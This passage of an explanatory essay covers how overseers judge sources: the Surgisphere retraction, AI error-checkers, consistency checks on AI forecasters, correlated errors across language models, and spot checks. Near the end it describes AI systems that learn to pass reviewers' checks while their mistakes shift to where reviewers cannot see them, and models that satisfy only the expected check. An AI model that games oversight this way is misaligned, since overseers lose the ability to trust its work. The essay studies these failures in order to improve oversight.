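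Surgisphere explained that one hospital in Asia had listed itself under Australasia. According to Mahase's *Covid-19*, the correction that followed lowered Australia's patient count from 609 to 63 and raised Asia's from 7,555 to 8,101. Both changes are 546, so the corrected numbers are consistent with each other. The journal added that the findings had not changed.

Lumley saw that the 63 remaining patients, less than a thousandth of the database, were the easiest part to check. Australia had a small outbreak and few large cities, so a handful of hospitals would have had to take part. Journalists at *The Guardian* had the same idea and contacted seven of them, five in Melbourne and two in Sydney. All seven denied any role and said they had never heard of Surgisphere, as StatsChat's *Chloroquine, yet again* (2020) recounts.

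*Open letter to MR Mehra, SS Desai, F Ruschitzka, and AN Patel* listed ten concerns about the study. One was that the data implied that hospitals working with Surgisphere had nearly 25% of all COVID-19 cases in Africa and 40% of the deaths, all with sophisticated electronic records. Soon afterwards the data scientist Peter Ellis argued, in Free Range Statistics' *A peer-reviewed study that probably used fabricated data* (2020), that the database probably didn't exist, noting that he could find only five Surgisphere employees on LinkedIn. By 8 June, as The NESS (2020) reported, *The Lancet* had marked the study as retracted.

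The retraction removed a reason to think hydroxychloroquine was harmful, but it was not evidence that the drug works. A randomised trial published the same week found no real benefit in taking it after exposure to the virus.

### When an explained discrepancy still counts

Surgisphere's explanation removed the contradiction, but it should not have restored much trust. Suppose that an error this glaring would appear in one in twenty genuine databases and half of invented ones. Finding such an error then multiplies the odds that the database was invented by 10. Suppose also that an honest company could explain the error 90% of the time, and a dishonest one could make up an explanation 80% of the time. The error and the explanation together still multiply the odds by about 9.

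These percentages are guesses, but they show that an explanation helps a source more when it would have been harder to give if the suspicion were true. Some of the psychologists who heard from Brown and Heathers sent the data, which showed exactly where the wrong sample size had come from. Surgisphere offered a sentence about a hospital it would not name. The only claim the journal's readers could look up was that the other 63 patients were really in Australia, and that claim turned out to be useful.

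Even a true explanation of an error can cast doubt on the rest of a document. The paper stated that Surgisphere validated its data against financial records and outside databases. If so, that process missed a hospital listed under the wrong continent, which supplied nine-tenths of the "Australian" patients. The *Open letter to MR Mehra, SS Desai, F Ruschitzka, and AN Patel* concluded that the whole database needed checking for errors. A typing error in one line of a table, by contrast, casts little doubt on a line typed separately.

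### AI tools that search papers for errors

The black plastic error prompted two projects that use AI to look for mistakes in papers, the Black Spatula Project and YesNoError, according to Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers*. The heise online article *No more calculation errors?* puts the Black Spatula Project's costs at 15 cents to several dollars per paper and its false alarms at around 10%.

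In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They considered about a third of the confirmed mistakes serious enough to affect the results or mislead a reader. To see how much the checker missed, they planted 90 errors in their own papers, and it found 60% of them.

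The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. If an overseer runs it on two rival papers, it will almost certainly flag mistakes in both, so the overseer has to ask which paper's conclusion depends on its mistakes.

A language model's bare verdict on a paper is even less useful. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three freely downloadable models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time can't distinguish good papers from bad ones.

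Google's Paper Assistant Tool splits a paper into sections, examines each one at length and then combines the reports. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested it on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 known errors. The tool found 26 of the errors (89.7%), compared with 16 (55.2%) for a single request to the same underlying model.

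The same table gives 21.1% for the best system in an earlier study. The GRIM test rules out a single run on these 29 errors, because six out of 29 is 20.7% and seven is 24.1%. The figure must come from a different set or from an average of several runs. Jayaram and colleagues warn that the earlier result isn't directly comparable, but they attribute this to a difference in grading.

Every paper in that test had a known error, so the result doesn't measure false alarms. Ratings from authors who tried earlier versions of the tool before two conferences give some idea of how common they are. Over 90% found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other described it as mostly or entirely grounded in fact.

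The most detailed comparison, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), measures both. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and gave the papers to 12 systems. One was their own, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers and retrieves the papers a document cites. The table shows the percentage of errors that some of the systems found in the astrophysics papers.

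| Type of error | Skepthical | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence request | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 80.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 55.8 | 13.3 |
| Mathematics | 73.8 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| Citations | 46.7 | 18.2 | 22.2 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| General | 82.2 | 72.7 | 66.7 | 48.8 | 26.7 |
| All | 70.6 | 61.3 | 60.5 | 36.7 | 11.9 |

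If Gemini 3.1 Pro finds nothing wrong after a one-sentence request, the overseer has learned almost nothing. Detailed instructions can make a large difference. When the researchers simply asked Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, for a referee report, it wrote no checking programs and found 42.2% of the numerical errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 checking programs and found 91.1% of the errors.

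Misquoted sources were the hardest errors to find in astrophysics, because a wrong citation can agree with everything else in the document. Skepthical did best at catching these errors because it always opened the cited papers, which Claude Code could have done but never did.

Checking a document against outside sources can cause false alarms, however. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that found 67 of 68 broken citations and cross-references planted in papers, with no false alarms. Its full set of checks also looked up references in outside databases. Another AI model judged 379 findings from the full set and called 14% correct, 60% false and the rest uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from searching for references by title.

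On papers without planted errors, most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested had false-alarm rates below 10%. That figure is somewhat generous because it counts only flags that the judges considered clearly false, not ambiguous ones. False alarms also varied widely by kind of error. Among the leading systems, 3% of flags about general problems were false, compared with 30% of flags about mathematics in the astrophysics papers and 67% in the machine-learning papers.

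The tool's false alarms about multiplication hardly matter, because an overseer can redo the calculation in seconds. Flags on proof steps are much harder to check, and they are also the most likely to be false.

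## What agreement between answers, or between sources, shows

An overseer who can question a source can run new consistency checks instead of relying on the numbers in a finished document. Asking "Are you sure?" will usually get a yes, but a different question may get an answer that contradicts an earlier one. The overseer can also put the same question to other sources and see whether they agree.

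### Asking one source related questions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes how to build such checks when nobody knows the right answers. The overseer looks for questions with a relation P that means their true answers must satisfy a relation Q. A source whose answers violate Q has made at least one mistake.

Their example is about the 2026 football World Cup. With an invented pair of answers, the check goes like this:

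1. Ask how likely Argentina is to win the tournament. Suppose the source says 50%.
2. Ask separately how likely Argentina is to get through the group stage. Suppose the source says 40%.
3. State the relation between the questions (P). A team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage.
4. Work out what that implies for the answers (Q). The second probability must be at least as high as the first.
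5. Compare. 40% is lower than 50%, so at least one answer is wrong.

The overseer has to know how a tournament works but doesn't need to know anything about the team. Many other relations are just as easy to verify. The probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other can't add up to more than 1, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to exactly 1, and the men's 100-metre record forecast for a later year can't be slower than the one forecast for an earlier year.

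A contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. The source may have overrated Argentina's chance of winning or underrated its chance of surviving the group stage. If a rival source had put the chance of winning at 10%, the contradiction would suggest that the first source was careless, but it would not show that 10% was right.

Hardly any source obeys these rules exactly, so the size of a violation matters. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure it by how much a gambler could be sure of winning from the forecaster. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election, and will bet at those odds, a gambler can sell it a $1 ticket on each party for 60 cents. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. In their version the prices move as people trade, and for an event with probability p and its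 opposite with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln{√[p(1 − q)] + √[(1 − p)q]}

Probabilities of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they give 0.057, nearly six times as much. This is reasonable because a source who can't decide between a risk of 1% and 11% is more confused than one who can't decide between 40% and 50%.

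### Tests on chess, forecasts and bail

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tried their method on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Leela scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting it cannot change who should win. Leela's score still changed by more than 0.25 on about 1,200 (0.6%) of 200,000 such boards. In a position from a real master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it gave Black a 0% chance.

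A novice who could never have beaten the program could still recognise these blunders. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Language models were much less consistent when they made forecasts. The table shows how often two OpenAI models violated a rule by more than 0.2, on scales from 0 to 1. For the last column, GPT-4 was told to write down the opposite question and answer both together.

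| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Records and running totals move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule for conditional probabilities | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instructions corrected violations of only the rule they addressed. A source who knows which check to expect can pass it without becoming more consistent in general.

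Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide whether 1,560 real suspects should get bail, then altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it when the record was made worse. We can tell that one decision in each of these pairs was wrong without knowing which one was right.

These models are old, and newer ones seem to do better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a 2025 study of forecasts on prediction markets, found that most models correctly handled outcomes that exclude or include one another. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that forecasting systems still commonly break elementary rules when they answer each question separately. An overseer should therefore ask related questions in separate conversations, since a model that can see its earlier answer can adjust the next one to fit.

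### Are coherent people more accurate?

Psychologists call a set of probabilities coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Studies in the 1980s and 1990s found no consistent link between people's coherence and their accuracy, but *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, argues that these studies were too small to detect one. Later studies found a link. For example, the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament were more coherent than the others.

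Researchers have used this link to combine forecasts. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd and colleagues, 2008) deals with experts who contradict themselves and skip questions. According to Collins and colleagues, giving more weight to the coherent forecasters made the group's forecasts about sport and the economy more accurate.

Karvetski and colleagues (2013) applied a similar method to general knowledge in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. According to Collins and colleagues, 58 psychology students rated related statements on 60 topics. On one topic, the students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either of them was. The first two probabilities should add up to the third.

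Suppose a student answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6. The method has two steps:

1. Find the closest coherent set of answers. The first two add up to 0.9, which is 0.3 too much, so move each answer by 0.1. This gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7.
2. Measure how far the answers moved. The distance is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.17. The larger this distance, the less weight the student gets in the group's average.

The true values are 1, 0 and 1, because Armstrong was first. The squared errors of the original answers add up to 0.29, and those of the corrected answers add up to 0.26. Moving to the nearest coherent set always reduces this total, because the true values are also coherent. But it doesn't always improve the answer the overseer cares about. Here the probability for Armstrong fell from 0.7 to 0.6, further from the true value of 1.

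Suppose another student believes that the moon landings were faked, and answers 0, 0 and 0. These answers are perfectly coherent, so this student gets the highest possible weight, but their squared errors add up to 2. The rules of probability restrict how beliefs fit together but barely restrict which beliefs a person starts from, so anyone who reasons carefully from a false premise will pass a coherence check.

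Coherence is therefore useful only as a sign of something else, such as knowledge. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject tend to answer coherently, while people who are guessing tend to contradict themselves. In problems where the right answer has to be calculated from given probabilities, breaking the rules of probability also causes errors directly. In their reanalysis, weighting by coherence helped with both kinds of task, although very uneven weights sometimes made the result worse. Coherence on one task was of limited use in predicting accuracy on another, so an overseer should ask related questions about the disputed subject itself.

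### Coherence in AI forecasters

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent AI forecasters are also accurate. They ran eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions whose outcomes had since become known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast, so lower is better. The table gives the correlation of that score with several other measures. A value near 1 means the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

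| Measure | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The ten rules together predicted forecasting accuracy only a little better than an exam unrelated to forecasting. This suggests that much of the link comes from stronger models being both more consistent and better at forecasting. Paleka and colleagues' second measure of inconsistency gave higher correlations for the ten rules, 0.85 and 0.66.

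The rule about conditional probabilities was much more informative than the rule about opposites, probably because it is harder to satisfy by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its forecasts to fit together. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules that the program used, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. Training for accuracy, however, seems to improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts, and its inconsistency fell although they had not trained it to be consistent.

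The adjusting program had only the numbers to work with, and they don't show which answer is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* improved both consistency and accuracy by also examining the reasoning behind the clashing forecasts. An overseer can examine a source's reasoning in a similar way. If a source gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, its reasons may show that it assumed a key player was injured in one answer and fit in the other, and the overseer can look up which is true.

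Even the correlation of 0.92 may not help much in choosing between two sources. It comes from comparing forecasters of very different ability, whereas two leading systems may break the rules about equally often. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, as it is for any check that both sources pass or both fail.

### When a second expert adds nothing

An overseer who cannot separate two sources by questioning them may look for a third who agrees with one of them. Goldman worked out when this helps. Suppose that expert X asserts a claim H, and expert Y then asserts it too. The likelihood ratio for H from both assertions is the product of two ratios:

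1. the probability that X asserts H if it is true, divided by the probability that X asserts it if it is false
2. the probability that Y agrees with X if H is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if H is false

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when it is true, the second ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief.

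The reflector doesn't have to agree every time. Suppose X answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. X's answer alone then gives a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The percentages in the table are invented.

| How Y forms an opinion | Y agrees if X is right | Y agrees if X is wrong | Combined ratio for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats whatever X says | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Repeats X now and then, whatever the truth | 40% | 40% | 4 |
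| Examines X's reasons critically | 95% | 60% | 6.3 |
| Investigates separately and is as reliable as X | 80% | 20% | 16 |

A second person's agreement can add evidence even if they have already heard the first person's view, provided they would have caught some of the first person's mistakes. The 112 lung specialists who signed Dieter Köhler's statement on air pollution did not correct his arithmetic error, so their signatures did little to confirm the resulting figure.

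Goldman concludes that a smaller group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. He says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, a novice would still not have to side with the creationists. But a novice often has little idea how independent the members of either group are.

### Coady's reply

The philosopher David Coady rejects the principle that people who merely follow an expert add no evidence. In *When experts disagree* (2006), he argues that Goldman's formal proof of this principle depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold.

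Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. Suppose several sensible people believe tomorrow will be cold only because a forecaster said so. They would have believed the forecaster whether or not the forecast was true, so they seem to be reflectors. But they chose this forecaster over others, perhaps because they know the forecaster's record. They may be good at judging who can predict the weather even if they are bad at predicting it themselves.

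Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the overseer thinks X is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a quack, who is right 50% of the time. X's word alone then gives a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Suppose also that Y adopts the opinions of 80% of experts and 20% of quacks, without examining any of those opinions.

- If H is true, the probability that X asserts it and Y follows is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.41.
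- If H is false, it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09.

The ratio has doubled to 4.6, although Y has no information about H. This example is consistent with Goldman's algebra, because from the overseer's point of view Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true. But Coady is right that agreement from uncritical followers can be evidence, which is easy to miss in the guru example.

Followers are useful in this way only while the overseer is unsure whether X is an expert. If the overseer already knows that X is, X's word gives a ratio of 9, and Y's agreement doesn't change it. Followers who picked X because X was already popular also add little, since each is mostly evidence of the early choices that made X popular.

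### AI systems that share errors

Asking several AI systems the same question takes little effort, and they usually answer without seeing each other's responses. But Goldman also points out that two experts can get their views from the same third party without influencing each other. Language models learn from much the same text, so they may learn the same mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The more accurate models, which an overseer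 would most like to consult, are therefore among the least independent sources.

To see how much this weakens a second opinion, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, the second model agrees with the first 80% of the time when the first is right and only 6.7% of the time (0.2 × 1/3) when it is wrong, so agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by 12. Now suppose the models are just as accurate, but the second misses half of the questions the first misses, and when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time. The second model then agrees 87.5% of the time when the first is right and 30% when it is wrong, so agreement multiplies the odds by only 2.9.

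Getting the same answer from one model many times is even weaker evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that a model's agreement with itself was a weak sign that its answer was correct. On most questions in a hard science test, the most consistent of the leading models gave the same answer in at least about 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong.

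### Thirty answers to a Fermi problem

Averaging might suit numerical estimates better, because a guess that is too high can cancel one that is too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 529 of the Fermi problems that Kalyan and colleagues collected. They got 2.51 million answers from 15 freely downloadable models and combined the answers from teams of 2 to 30 copies of the same model.

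The error of a team of thirty, measured in orders of magnitude, was typically only 1.7% smaller than a single answer's, and the largest reduction for any model was 5.4%. If the errors on each question had been independent and equally likely to be high or low, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

The copies did not influence one another. On each question, the copies' answers varied at random around that model's average answer, and combining thirty answers removed most of this variation. But the average was usually far from the truth, and adding more copies does not change it. This gap between the average and the truth, which all the copies shared, accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors.

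The usual formula for the number of independent answers that N correlated ones are worth is

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of two answers. It was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for two from different models. Ten answers from one model are therefore worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.906), or 1.09 independent answers. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.906, or 1.10.

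Suppose an overseer uses such answers to choose between two claims that differ by a factor of ten. Assume the average answer exactly matches one of the claims and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, which is generous for these models.

| Answers | Effective number | Likelihood ratio for the matching claim |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.6 |
| Ten from the same model | 1.09 | 1.7 |
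| Ten from different models | 1.58 | 2.2 |
| Ten with independent errors | 10 | 148 |

An overseer who treats the ten answers as independent will think the question is almost settled, even though the ten together give barely more evidence than one would.

Answers can agree closely and still be far off. In teams of five, the middle half of the answers to a typical question spanned a factor of only 1.6, but a single answer was off by a factor of about 190 on average. Fortuna and Bertalanič then let the copies read one another's answers and revise their own. Two rounds of revision shrank the spread by 93% but left the shared error essentially unchanged. Copies that revised without seeing other answers improved at least as much.

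Different models also tended to be wrong in the same direction. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so their estimates skewed toward about two million, though this explained only about a sixth of the shared error. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of one model. However, none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

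The study has important limits. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested small models with extended reasoning switched off, and the answer key contains mistakes, although removing the suspect questions made little difference. More capable models probably make smaller errors, but that alone would not make their errors independent.

### Larger models, and where agreement counts for more

Larger models share errors too. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 67 of them, including leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All 67 were wrong on the same 5.2% of questions, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between them. The formula for the effective number may therefore still make a unanimous answer look safer than it is. AI judges also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten AI judges provided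 about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting often failed to select the correct answer. When several models missed a question, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong answer.

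Agreement is much stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that whole panels almost never agreed on the same wrong answer to competition mathematics problems, where wrong answers vary widely. On graduate-level science questions with a few options to choose from, whole panels agreed on the same wrong answer 3% of the time, and a unanimous panel was right only about 77% of the time. An overseer can therefore ask for a number or a name instead of offering a choice between the two rival claims. Two systems that calculate the same seven-digit total are probably both right, unless they misread the question in the same way.

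Instructions to think differently don't reliably produce independent answers. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a failed effort to improve majority voting on competition mathematics by giving each attempt its own strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first.

Goldman's account suggests looking for a source that would have reached a different answer if the first had been wrong. A system that opens the public register can catch an error that every other system has memorised. Having a second system look up a value for each factor in a Fermi estimate seems more useful than asking it to guess again, because the overseer can then check the entry in the same register. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test whether this would reduce the shared error in such estimates.

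## Spot checks, and sources that expect them

A book may make hundreds of claims, and few readers have time to look up more than a handful. In a spot check, an overseer fully verifies a small sample of a source's claims and uses the results to judge the rest.

### Epistemic spot checks

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, spent several years spot-checking the books she read. She picked claims from the first few chapters and investigated them to decide whether the book was worth her time. In *Epistemic Spot Check The Fate of Rome Kyle Harper* (2019), she examined a book that blames climate change and infectious disease for the fall of Rome. She also turned its claims into questions on a prediction market, where several people forecast her answers before she gave them.

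She found one minor flaw. Harper says nobody surpassed Roman ships until the 14th century, but China did so in the 13th. In her follow-up, *Epistemic (Spot Check?)* (2019), Van Nostrand writes that she did not consider this fatal. The error is weak evidence that Harper was careless, but his argument about climate and disease doesn't depend on when China built better ships.

In *Epistemic Spot Checks The Fall of Rome* (2019), she checked another book about Rome, spending 10 to 45 minutes on each question. She estimated what she would conclude if she spent ten hours on the question, which is a more honest way to report a quick search than marking claims true or false.

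At first she checked claims as she came to them. She stopped partly because it was "too easy to turn into cheap shots", according to *Epistemic Spot Check Changes*. For books on mental health, she decided to read the introduction and at least one more chapter before checking anything, so she could see what the author was trying to show.

Van Nostrand later doubted the method. It worked well enough for catching obvious flaws, but when using it she tended to check claims that were easy to prove rather than important. She also tended to either trust a book or not, which doesn't suit a book that is badly flawed but full of insight. Some claims were also too broad to check. When she looked into whether Britain's patent laws had favoured industry, she found scholars disagreeing about whether those laws were strong or weak, so she again had to decide which experts to trust. In *Cassette Tape Thoughts*,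 she describes a new aim of working out how the parts of a book's argument fit together as well as whether each part is true.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose 10% of a book's claims are false, and the overseer checks ten at random without making any mistakes. Each claim has a 90% chance of passing, so the probability that all ten pass is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates.

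| Share of claims that are false | Ten checks all pass | Thirty checks all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% |

Dividing one row by another gives a likelihood ratio. Ten clean checks favour an error rate of 5% over one of 20% by 5.6 to 1, and thirty favour it by about 170 to 1. Ten checks are therefore enough to expose a very unreliable book, but not to show that a book is reliable. Even if a quarter of the claims were false, all ten checks would pass about 6% of the time.

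A low error rate also doesn't mean that the conclusion is right. Suppose a report makes 200 claims and only one is false, but the conclusion depends on it. An overseer who checks 20 claims at random has a 10% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 100 to have an even chance. Suppose the overseer instead reads the argument first and lists ten claims that the conclusion seems to depend on. If there is an 80% chance that the false claim is on the list, an overseer who checks those ten has an 80% chance of finding it, with half as many checks.

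Checking the claims a conclusion depends on is better for deciding whether to accept it, while checking random claims is better for judging how careful the source was with everything the overseer will not check. A sample of suspicious claims would exaggerate the error rate, and a sample from the opening chapters may understate it if the author was more careful there. Error rates can also mislead when comparing two rival sources, because a source who adds a hundred correct but irrelevant dates to a hundred other claims halves their error rate without improving the argument.

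Neither kind of sample includes what the source left out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. To catch omissions, an overseer has to start from a list of what a complete argument should contain.

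### Gell-Mann checks

An overseer can spot-check a source without looking anything up if the source has also covered a subject the overseer knows. Readers often notice that a newspaper has garbled their own field, then believe its report on something else. The novelist Michael Crichton called this Gell-Mann amnesia, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. The online essay *Gell-Mann checks* recommends using the part you know to judge the rest instead.

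A spot check on one subject works only if the source treats other subjects the same way. The essay's author had found a philosophy teacher convincing until the teacher got nuclear power wrong. But a philosophy teacher doesn't claim to know about reactors, so the mistake is weak evidence about his philosophy. A newspaper claims to cover nuclear power as rigorously as politics, so its mistakes about one are better evidence about its coverage of the other.

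This evidence weakens quickly as the source becomes less likely to be equally careful about the overseer's subject and the disputed one. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful source makes a mistake in 10% of its articles on the overseer's subject, and a careless one in 50%. An article is then five times as likely to contain a mistake if the source is careless. If the source is certain to be equally careful about the disputed subject, the ratio is also 5 there. Suppose instead that there is only a 50% chance of this, that otherwise the source's care on one subject is unrelated to its care on the other, and that half of all sources are careful on each subject. The ratio for the disputed subject then falls to 2. If the chance is 20%, it falls to 1.3.

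The essay also argues that a mistake about a difficult subject should count less against a newspaper than a mistake about an easy one. AI systems complicate this, because they sometimes fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool that made mistakes in drawing diagrams. People used the tool less after seeing more mistakes, but mistakes on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than mistakes on hard ones. They may have been right not to give the easy failures extra weight. An overseer who wants to judge what an AI system says about a contract learns more from testing it on a contract they already understand than from asking it a riddle.

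### Track records

A track record is a series of spot checks spread over time. The overseer can wait for the answers to become obvious instead of looking them up. In Goldman's example, a novice can't judge a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe when it is made, but can see on the day whether it was right. If someone keeps making such predictions correctly, the novice can infer that this person has special knowledge without learning what it is.

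Goldman adds that many expert answers are too specific to be lucky guesses. A doctor who finds the right medicine has picked it from tens of thousands. A correct yes-or-no forecast is much weaker evidence, because a guesser would be right half the time. Two good forecasters are also hard to tell apart. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, the worse one will have the better record about 18% of the time after 20 yes-or-no forecasts each, and still about 4% of the time after 100 each.

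Records that long are rare. Goldman suggests that a novice who has verified a few experts can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or recommend.

Huang's *Track Records* shows that this can go wrong even when everyone's record is complete, accurate and public. In her computer simulation, scientists try to estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin once per round and predicts the next toss. When they form opinions only from their own tosses, those with the best records soon tend to have the most accurate opinions. When they also adopt some of the opinions of whoever has the best record so far, the community as a whole becomes less accurate, and a scientist's record becomes a much poorer guide to accuracy.

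The trouble starts when a few scientists get good records by chance and others copy them. Opinions then converge before the records are very informative, and after that the scientists' records are too similar to distinguish them well. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who believes 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, and one who believes 72% has an error of 0.2104.

Waiting for 50 tosses before consulting anyone greatly improved the community's accuracy. Having half the scientists choose their advisers at random helped less. Huang contrasts her result with a more optimistic model by Bruner and Holman, in which scientists learn slowly whom to consult and see only the records of those they have consulted. Her simulation includes no complete novices, so it applies to laypeople mainly through Goldman's suggestion that they trust whoever the experts recommend. An overseer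 comparing two sources should prefer long records, and forecasts that each source made before hearing the other's.

### When the source expects the check

So far, the source has not known which check was coming. Suppose instead that a source knows, and can prepare false claims so that 90% of them pass, up from 20% in the earlier example, while 95% of true claims still pass. If A is right, the chance that A passes and B fails is 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.095. If B is right, the chance is 0.90 × 0.05, or 0.045, so this result is only about twice as likely when A is right.

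| | Unprepared false claims | Prepared false claims |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that pass | 20% | 90% |
| How often exactly one rival passes | 77% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio when that happens | 76 | 2.1 |
| Ratio from one claim passing, with the rival unchecked | 4.75 | 1.06 |

An overseer who doesn't notice the change is worse off than one who never ran the check. Suppose they first think B is ten times as likely to be right as A, and then A passes and B fails. If they use the old ratio of 76, they will favour A by 7.6 to 1, when they should still favour B by almost 5 to 1.

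Expecting a check can also make a source more accurate. Van Nostrand has described an author who had read her spot checks and, while writing a book, felt as though Van Nostrand were looking over their shoulder. This works only when it is easier to pass the check by being right than by just looking right.

A source can become good at passing a check without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose an AI system makes 30 mistakes in every 100 answers, and reviewers would notice 20 of them. If training removes only those 20, the system makes 10 mistakes instead of 30, but the reviewers, who used to catch two-thirds of its mistakes, now catch none. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call this effect optimisation pressure in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), and expect it to concentrate the mistakes in AI-written research where human reviewers are least likely to find them.

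### Training on human approval

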